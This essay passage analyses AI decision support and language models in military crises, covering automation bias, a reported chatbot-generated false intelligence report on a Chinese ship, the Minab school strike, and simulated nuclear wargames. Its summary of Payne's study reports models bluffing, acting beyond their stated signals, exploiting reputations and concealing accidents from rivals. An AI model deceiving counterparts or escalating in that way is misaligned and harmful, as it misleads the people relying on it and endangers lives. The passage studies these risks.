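Respondents in the experiment were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Real leaders may not have that confirmation. A steering wheel lying in the road is an index, but a software setting is hard to see from outside. A government could announce that a computer now controls its missiles and secretly keep a person in charge. Without proof, the announcement is a signal in Jervis's sense and is easy to fake.

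The nearest historical case, the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, kept a person in charge. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it can't have done much to make Soviet threats more believable.

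Schwartz and Horowitz tested only threats, not whether anyone would believe a promise that an automated system would hold its fire. RAND expected machines to be especially bad at understanding signals of de-escalation. An officer like Perroots could choose to keep his aircraft where they were, but he would not have had that choice if his force had automated its response to an alert in order to look resolute.

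## What does AI decision support take from a commander who still decides?

A decision-support system leaves an officer like Perroots free to wait. The Pentagon's principles for military AI still make people responsible for exercising judgement over it, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). But a commander depends on work his staff do before a question reaches him, and software now does part of that work. It used to take the staff hours, which gave someone time to raise a doubt or suggest ringing the other side.

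### From a sensor report to an order

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photo shows empty garages at a rival's missile base. A regional commander has to decide whether to put his own forces on alert.

| Step | Staff without the software | Staff with it | What could interrupt the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the change | An analyst compares photographs | Software flags the empty garages | The analyst recalls that this brigade trains every April |
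| Combine reports | Officers from several branches compare photographs, intercepts and ship movements | A platform such as Maven puts everything on one screen | The officers disagree |
| Judge intent | A specialist on the country writes an assessment | A chatbot drafts it | The specialist asks an attaché to ring a contact |
| Draw up options | Planners spend hours matching weapons to targets | Software ranks targets and suggests weapons | News arrives that the brigade has gone home |
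| Decide | The commander | The commander | He phones his counterpart |
| Send the order | Staff officers | Staff officers, with faster tools | The commander calls the order back |

Armed forces already use software for most of these steps. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

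A call to the rival could come while the staff are judging intent or while the commander is deciding. Such calls were rare, since Beijing was leaving them unanswered long before staff officers had chatbots. Doubts within the staff were far more common, and software is more likely to suppress those. If a program does the comparing, the analyst who knows about the April training may never see the photograph. A force can avoid this by sending her everything the program flags, but then it loses much of the time it hoped to save.

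### Less time

Advanced AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, according to a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Military Times cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the war with Iran, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably picked many of them in advance, so nobody had to choose each one at that speed. By the White House's count, the number of targets hit passed 13,000 within 38 days.

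The Americans seem to have used the time they saved to hit more targets, as one would expect in a war they had chosen to fight, where nobody would have contacted Tehran about each target. In a crisis, where both sides might prefer not to fight, a commander would have more reason to use spare minutes to think. The figures also measure output, so we can't tell from them whether any particular officer deliberated for less time than he would have before.

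AI may even slow some decisions. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2024 that leaders might pause to consider how much a rival's software was shaping its moves, or whether a video was a deepfake. Such doubts would give a leader a good reason to call the other side.

### Automation bias

More time does little for an officer who sees no reason to doubt what is on his screen. In one of the largest tests of this in a military setting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People gave an answer, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser sounded.

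People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and that over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not carry over to an air-defence crew. If it does, an armed force is most at risk while its people are still new to the software. Maven's users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, so at least about half of those using it in September had started that year.

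Trained crews have also trusted automation too readily. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after their software misidentified the aircraft as missiles. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, blamed uncritical trust in automation.

Defense One (2026) highlighted two newer studies of chatbots. In the first, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong and let them consult a chatbot, secretly controlling whether it answered correctly. In their first experiment, people scored 25 percentage points higher than those working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and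 Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

On those figures, a chatbot that is right nine times in ten would raise the average score by 21 points (nine tenths of 25, less one tenth of 15). An army that cared only about average accuracy should issue it to everyone. But when the chatbot was wrong, officers would score lower and feel more confident than if they had worked alone. That trade-off may be acceptable for sorting supply requests, but not for deciding whether a rival is about to attack.

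The second study, from Princeton, found that a popular chatbot's ordinary replies had much the same effect on people as evidence picked to support what they already believed. An analyst who already suspects a ship of smuggling could easily leave such a conversation convinced.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a false alarm of roughly this kind for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They wrote that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

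According to the account Schuler summarises, an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and secret intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The report was formatted like any other, and according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026), commanders took it to be accurate.

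The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage.

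All of this comes from people CNN did not name. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) adds that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, made no immediate comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

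Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter relies on the press reports, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

"Almost started a war" may be too strong. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. China denied it, but Washington was not convinced, and the ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The affair left Beijing with a lasting grievance, but there was no fighting. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship by force during a regional war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection. Still, most such boardings would probably lead to a furious diplomatic quarrel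 rather than a war.

The *Yinhe* incident also shows that American intelligence could be badly wrong about a Chinese cargo without using a chatbot. In 2026, unlike in the *Yinhe* case, few steps separated one analyst's question from the launch of aircraft.

According to the published account, Americans caught the error inside their own chain of command, and the account doesn't mention anyone contacting China. It isn't clear that a call would have worked. A warning would have deprived the boarding party of surprise, and a Chinese official would have denied the charge, as in 1993, whether or not it was true. Shipping documents from the port of loading might have been more persuasive, though getting them could have taken days. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on that same September did not yet exist.

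CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the US military has no joint guidelines for catching them. The boarding stopped only because officials chose to look more closely, and they may not do so next time. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI specialist quoted by Feng, recommends the old intelligence practice of checking a claim against several sources.

### Petrov's advantage over the commanders

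Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. It rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

He later gave several reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected the missiles until some minutes later. He also admitted that he had never been sure, and put the odds at about even. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

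Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him would probably have wanted radar confirmation, so popular accounts tend to overstate his role when they make him the only thing that prevented a nuclear war. His report did spare those officers from having to judge the warning in a few frightened minutes, in a year when Soviet leaders were already nervous.

Petrov and the Americans who stopped the boarding both found a machine's error without help from the adversary. But Petrov had the advantage of knowing that a machine had raised the alarm. He was an engineer who understood the system's weak points, and the message on his screen came with no explanation written by a person. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship were reading what looked like a colleague's considered work. If they had read in the report's first line that a chatbot had identified the cargo,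 someone would probably have checked the claim before the aircraft took off.

Neither case involved a personal tie, and an American officer would hardly have confirmed or denied a launch to a Soviet lieutenant colonel anyway. Here software threatens one person's judgement more than personal ties.

### Fewer people, and the school in Minab

When fewer people handle the evidence, someone who knows better has fewer chances to catch an error. CSET reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven could do targeting work with about 20 people that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

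If each reader of a report had an independent 20% chance of noticing a mistake (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of them would notice it would be 89% with ten readers and 36% with two. The real loss from having fewer readers is smaller, because people in one office share the same blind spots and often assume that somebody else has checked.

The strike on the school in Minab has become the main test of these arguments. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 dead, scores of them young children. A UN mission later counted 157.

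The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone and there was a sports field on the asphalt. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command.

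Gizmodo reports that officials told the Times AI was "unlikely" to be the cause of the deadly school strike in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who also blamed people. Others had suspected Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military uses inside Maven. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Claude helps identify points of interest there but does not explicitly create targets.

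Reporting in September made that defence harder to sustain. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven behind the strike. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of the American reporting by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), adds that an American analyst had noticed the building's new use as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

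People put the school on the list years before Claude or the current Maven existed, and a mistaken belief about the software probably helped to keep it there. Staff who thought Maven was checking had less reason to look at a photograph. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by October, and cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, the retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. That is probably true, but a person's final decision is a weak safeguard if they assume the target has already been checked.

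Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike broke the laws of war and that nobody should excuse it as a blameless mistake. In its view, the question is whether the military took all feasible precautions, and looking at recent images of the building was clearly feasible.

Outdated data had contributed to a similar disaster in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the Central Intelligence Agency had used old maps and picked the wrong building. One intelligence officer doubted the target and phoned colleagues, but his doubts never reached anyone who could stop the attack. A good database would have done more to protect the embassy than his calls did. Likewise, if software had connected the two American systems, the analyst's 2019 note might have saved the school.

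Evidence that AI targeting reduces such mistakes overall is hard to find. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no such evidence from early American use of AI in Somalia, and reported that civilian harm rose after its introduction. The US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the software may not have caused the rise.

The shortage of people with targeting skills predates the software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder. He said he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

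### What a commander can't explain on the phone

A call between commanders works best when each can say what worries him. If an officer tells his counterpart that fuel trucks left a certain depot on Tuesday, the counterpart can answer that they are going to an exercise and name the place, which the first officer can then check. Johnson did something similar in 1967 when he reminded Kosygin that Soviet ships could see the American carriers.

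An officer whose software rates an attack as 80% likely can repeat the number to his counterpart, but if he doesn't know which observations produced it, the counterpart can't tell which observation to correct. The counterpart may also hear the number as a threat or an excuse.

The best evidence is indirect. In an exercise that the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024, the people playing decision-makers wanted to know why the AI system recommended what it did before they would trust it, and they weighed its advice against that of the human experts at the table. This is reassuring, but it is in tension with studies of automation bias. The participants had experts in the room and time to question them, whereas a duty officer at night may have only the AI system to consult.

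Nobody has tested what happens when such an officer then has to persuade a rival. Even without AI, secrecy would keep him from telling a foreign general which intercept or satellite revealed the trucks, and an experienced analyst's hunch is also hard to explain on the phone. Software could make the conversation easier if it listed the observations behind its estimate and marked those that an officer may disclose.

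### Less practice in judging an adversary as a person

Milley had met Li and spoken with him several times before October 2020. If staff officers rely on AI summaries of what a rival general is likely to do, they may spend less time reading his speeches, meeting him or arguing about him, and get worse at predicting his actions themselves.

Studies of other skills suggest that people can lose them quickly when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors working without the AI found such growths in 28% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients might explain part of the drop. Defense One quotes a warning that AI may discourage experienced intelligence analysts from using the intuitive strategies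 that help them find rare exceptions.

Nobody can check a reading of a general's intentions afterwards, as doctors can when they spot a growth. People were never very good at reading intentions, as Chamberlain found, so there may be less skill to lose than in medicine. The loss could still matter in deciding whether to believe a voice on the phone, the one area where acquaintance helps. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools in hostile hands are eroding leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). Leaders who can't trust videos or documents have more reason to rely on people they know.

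Rivals also have to judge the commander, who may be harder to read if software shapes his choices. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an American national security council run by AI with one made up of people in a 2024 war game about Taiwan. The China team grew more willing to move aggressively against the AI council, seemingly because it saw that the council wanted to minimise confrontation. The human council also gave way on one point, deciding not to use force to defend two outlying islands. But it still looked firm, because it sent warships to escort vessels through the blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. This was a single game with Americans playing China, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

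### Would a commander spend the time saved on a call?

Wheeler and Holmes both believe that leaders come to trust each other by meeting in person, which gives them more reason than most scholars to distrust automation. Yet in joint work from 2025, they describe benefits that AI could bring to decisions in a nuclear crisis.

Several benefits seem realistic. Frightened staff tend to settle on one explanation, and a program can quickly list others, including innocent ones. Software can search decades of false alarms for one that resembles the current warning, or show a commander how his own alert will appear on the other side's radar. People also misread good data. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, after officers reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had correctly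 recorded it climbing.

Faster analysis could also give a commander time to call the other side. In an invented example, he has 25 minutes before missiles would land. His staff need 12 minutes to assess the warning and 5 to send an order, which leaves 8, too few for a 10-minute call through interpreters. If software cuts the assessment to 4 minutes, he has 16 and can make the call. If the rival then buys faster missiles that cut the warning time to 17 minutes, he has 8 again and can't make the call.

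Several things would have to be true for him to use the spare minutes that way:

- His deadline would have to depend on events, such as when the missiles will land. If his orders require a decision as soon as the analysis is ready, faster analysis only brings the decision forward.
- Someone with authority to speak would have to answer. Eight extra minutes make no difference to a hotline procedure that allows 48 hours.
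- He would have to be able to afford to reveal his suspicion. That is easier when he is puzzled by a rival's move than when he is about to board a ship.
- His procedures would have to make the call somebody's job. Otherwise the staff will probably use the time to ask the software for more options, which is easier than ringing an adversary.
- He would have to be ready to change his mind. In the invented example of the two phone calls, an officer with too much faith in his sensor struck even after a trusted friend had reassured him.

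Armed forces could arrange some of these on their own. They could write the call into their checklists and base deadlines on when the threat will arrive. But they would need the other side's cooperation to ensure that someone answers the call.

Most crises also unfold more slowly than a missile attack. Milley and Li went more than six months without speaking in 2020, and nobody blamed a lack of staff time in Washington. Faster analysis would not have brought the call sooner.

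## What happens when AI systems face each other in a crisis?

An officer may lose the chance to wait or call the other side if his rival has similar software and the two systems start responding to each other. Researchers have studied this by comparing armed forces with financial markets, where programs have reacted to each other for decades, and by having language models play rival governments.

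### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, gave an early warning of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). In a hypothetical example of how one might start, two countries, Blue and Red, fly armed drones along a disputed border and let software manage them.

1. A gust of wind pushes a Red drone a few hundred metres over the line.
2. Within a second, Blue's software classes this as a probe and points a tracking radar at the drone.
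3. Red's software detects the radar, which usually comes on before a missile launch, and sends seven more drones to protect the first.
4. Blue's software now counts eight drones and classes them as an attack. Its standing instructions allow it to fire on an attack, so it fires.
5. Red's software fires back at the radar that guided the missiles.
6. About 20 seconds after the gust, an alert appears in front of the duty officers on both sides. Each officer's log shows the other side escalating.

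This is inadvertent escalation, because both commanders deliberately switched on their systems, but neither wanted a fight or foresaw how the other's system would react. Nothing malfunctioned, and testing would probably not have warned them, since the loop appears only when the two systems meet and rivals don't test their weapons together.

The strength of each side's replies, rather than their speed, determines whether a clash grows. Suppose each side answers every move with one that is 20% stronger, to be safe. After one reply from each side, the moves are 1.44 times as strong, and after ten such exchanges they are 38 times as strong. If each reply is instead 20% weaker, the moves shrink to about 1% of their original strength after ten exchanges. People can misjudge how strongly to reply without any software.

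The speed of the replies determines whether anyone can change them in time. At one second per reply, ten exchanges take 20 seconds. At ten minutes per reply, they take more than three hours, which is long enough for a general to phone his counterpart and learn about the wind. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that diplomats have less time to settle a crisis if AI produces engagements that nobody intended.

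### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts that track the value of the stock market. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price.

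High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling program responded to the high trading volume by selling faster. Others have since stressed different causes, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day.

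The futures stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to come back. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares, some made at a penny a share. Regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania sees them as a promising model for military AI.

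These safeguards would be hard to copy in a flash war. The exchange could pause everyone at once because everyone was trading on its machines, but no authority could pause both Blue and Red. If Blue paused alone, it would have to trust Red not to take advantage. A missile strike also can't be cancelled afterwards, as a trade can.

Other differences make a flash war less likely. Traders' orders arrive almost instantly, while a ballistic missile can take half an hour and a fleet can take days. If a missile will land in 25 minutes, a system that decides in one second has little advantage over an officer who takes ten minutes. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that logistics slow physical war, but cyberwar already moves at machine speed. The danger is greatest where an attack takes less time than a human decision, as in cyberattacks or fights between drones a few kilometres apart.

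Rules that require a person to approve firing would also interrupt the loop. If Blue had followed such a rule for its first shot, the invented clash would have paused at step 4, with eight drones in the air and nobody hurt. The safeguard is weaker if automation bias leads the officer to approve whatever the screen recommends.

The crash also suggests a reason for optimism. Many firms' trading programs shut themselves off when prices began moving strangely, which deepened the fall because fewer buyers were left. In a military stand-off, the same kind of automatic shutdown would help. If Red's software had stopped when it encountered something it could not interpret, seven drones would not have taken off.

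The analogy makes a sudden clash between machines believable, but it is weaker evidence that the clash would become a war. The officers in the invented case would learn that they had lost some drones and a radar, then have to decide whether to keep fighting. Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that people respond mildly to such losses. The officers would find it harder to stop if the return fire had killed the radar's crew.

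### Language models as heads of state

Most simulations of AI in a crisis test how strongly a model responds to a rival's moves. Because they proceed in turns and don't penalize slow decisions, they can't show whether a flash war would happen.

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, often suddenly and unpredictably, but they rarely launched nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and national-security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

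Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation for *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

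Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival's honesty, then forecast the rival's next move. It then publicly signaled what it would do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The rival saw the signal and the action on the following turn.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne described them in words and hid their numerical scores from the models. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won outright.

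In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

| Model | Actions close to its signal | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games won |
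|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 33% |

GPT-5.2 played very differently when a deadline would settle the winner. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of those games. On the last turn of one such game, its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

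No model conceded anything in Payne's 21 games, although the list of possible actions included eight ways to give ground, starting with a symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model chose was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. After one side took a nuclear step, from announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons to using them, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

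### Trust and reputation between models

The models formed expectations of particular opponents, and these were often accurate. About two-thirds of Claude's forecasts were close to what the rival did, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. Claude called GPT-5.2 one of the "systematic bluffers", and GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude tended to do more than it had announced.

Reputations could form between the models only because Payne's software showed each one its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, along with a longer record of serious deceptions.

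At low levels of the escalation ladder, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but in the middle, around the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An adversary who had learned to trust Claude at low levels would therefore have been wrong to trust it when the stakes rose. People can also build trust and then break it, as the Soviet assurances about Cuba showed.

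A model's reputation could also mislead a rival that had read it correctly until then. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 repeatedly signalled stronger action than it took. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but used only conventional forces. Gemini cited this gap and forecast a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne raises the possibility that GPT-5.2 was exploiting its reputation, but it may have become more willing to escalate as the deadline approached.

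A human counterpart can change in the same way when his government does, but an armed force can replace a model overnight while keeping its name and its place in the command post. Past conduct would be poor evidence of what the new version will do. Fearon's argument that liars suffer consequences also weakens, because a government could blame the old version for any broken promise and start again with a clean record.

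The models mostly recognised restraint but didn't return it. In games without a deadline, opponents predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and they took territory from it. In one game, Claude opened cautiously and Gemini de-escalated in response, but Claude then gradually out-escalated Gemini and won. Restraint was safe only when GPT-5.2 played itself, in a 40-turn game where neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

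Mutual credibility did not prevent escalation either. When Claude played itself, the two sides rated each other's word as more credible than in any other game, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

In the invented phone call, by contrast, a trusted friend's reassurance stopped a strike. It worked because the officer was afraid of being attacked and could relax once he believed that no attack was coming. Payne's players mostly wanted territory, so a rival who would reliably hold back was an opportunity. A personal tie that makes reassurance believable should therefore help most when both sides are frightened, and it could do harm when one of them is greedy.

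The accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, are the most troubling part of the study for anyone who hopes that machines could run a hotline. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Payne's prompts invited that side to consider telling its rival, but no model ever did so. The rivals usually took the accidents as evidence of bad character, which is the bias that Johnson warns about in human leaders.

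India admitted its stray missile, though only after two days, whereas the models kept quiet about their accidents. The rules of the game may partly explain their silence. An accident often gained territory for the side that had it, and a rival would have had no way to check that it was an accident.

### Prompts that reduce escalation

A model's aggression also depends on its setup. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the Rivera experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tested whether an officer with no technical background could make it less aggressive, running the 14-day game ten times for each change and comparing average escalation scores.

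| Change | Reduction in escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add about 50 words of advice on escalation | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Ask the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting | 57% |
| Cut the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero | 48% |

With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions disappeared altogether. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep such models out of national-security work are premature.

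They have a point about the earlier alarm, but their calming prompt would be harder to apply to a real rivalry. One model played all eight countries in their test, so every country got the prompt at once, whereas a government can write prompts only for its own system. Payne's games suggest what could happen to a player that holds back alone, although he tested different models in a harsher game.

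Changes to a scenario's wording can also make models more likely to escalate. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) added sentences to crisis scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of eight models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use significantly more often, by up to eight percentage points.

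### Does talking to each other help?

Payne's models could make public statements, but these were mostly threats and declarations. Only 27% of the 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") were followed by any de-escalation from the rival.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the effect of conversation more directly. Two copies of the same model (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet or Google's Gemini) played a game with the payoffs of Fearon's two gunslingers, who each do best with a surprise attack but prefer peace to a gunfight. In each round, both copies chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game.

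Without communication, 65% of the games ended in war, compared with 42.5% when the two agents could post public messages. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", so that neither side had to fear a surprise attack. In another, an agent answered a friendly proposal by posting that it was attacking now.

It is doubtful that the messages themselves prevented war, because nearly all the wars began in the first round (51 of 52 without messages and 33 of 34 with them), before agents could read each other's messages. The channel reduced war mainly in that round, perhaps because agents were more willing to wait when they knew they would be able to talk. If people behave the same way, a hotline could help before anyone uses it.

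The remaining wars were also more one-sided. The number of games in which both agents attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, while the number in which one attacked a peaceful opponent went from 25 to 27. The channel seems to have prevented most mutual attacks, but surprise attacks on peaceful opponents were no less common.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that messages also make models more predictable. They had four small models play 19,200 ten-round matches across four simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

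Without messages, the models changed their choice from one round to the next 64% of the time, and two of them mostly alternated between choices. When each side first sent a one-sentence message, the rate fell to 19%, and the models chose the mutually beneficial action more often and scored higher. But messages made the models less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting.

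That is encouraging, because much of the danger in a crisis comes from not knowing what the other side will do next. But a small model that switches its choice every round poorly represents the systems an army would buy, and none of these games gave an agent as strong a reason to lie as a real surprise attack would.

### How much the simulations can tell us

Four objections are common:

- Playing a national leader in a game is different from advising a real one.
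- The scenarios invite drama.
- Models change within months.
- Human players escalate too.

The most obvious difference from real use is that the models play national leaders. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to draft options for a staff officer, who could reject them. The systems in the flash war argument are also mostly air-defence and drone software rather than language models, and they may follow rules unrelated to how a chatbot plays a president.

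Jensen and colleagues' benchmark tests something closer to an adviser's job. They gave eight models many versions of 151 scenarios and asked each model to pick a course of action from a list, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. In 24% of cases, its five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

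Payne's rules reward escalation, and his prompts encourage it. In one scenario, the side that strikes first will probably survive and the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation", so a model that never used nuclear weapons there would have been playing badly.

Touchent (2026) went further in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, with a board game in which a nuclear strike on a defenceless opponent always wins and brings no retaliation. All three studies used GPT-5.2, so comparing its results shows how much the set-up matters.

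| Test of GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: choosing from a list in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence*: games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*: games with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent: board game against a defenceless opponent | 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows count different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they vary too widely for any single figure to represent the model's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Launch rates can also depend on language. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In a follow-up with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%. Five of the nine models he tested launched nearly every time, whatever the language.

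Developers have already replaced the models that Payne tested. The characters he attributed to them may not persist in newer models, and they don't even carry over between experiments. In Chupilkin's game, Sonnet started no wars unless he added a third player or announced when the game would end, while GPT-5 was the most warlike model.

The effect of deadlines looks more durable. When Chupilkin told agents that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war, usually in the first round. With no future after round ten, agents have no reason to keep the peace in round ten, so they have none in round nine, and so on back to the start. Payne saw GPT-5.2 change in the same direction in a different game. A government that sends an ultimatum to a rival relying on such a model would probably get a worse response if it set a deadline.

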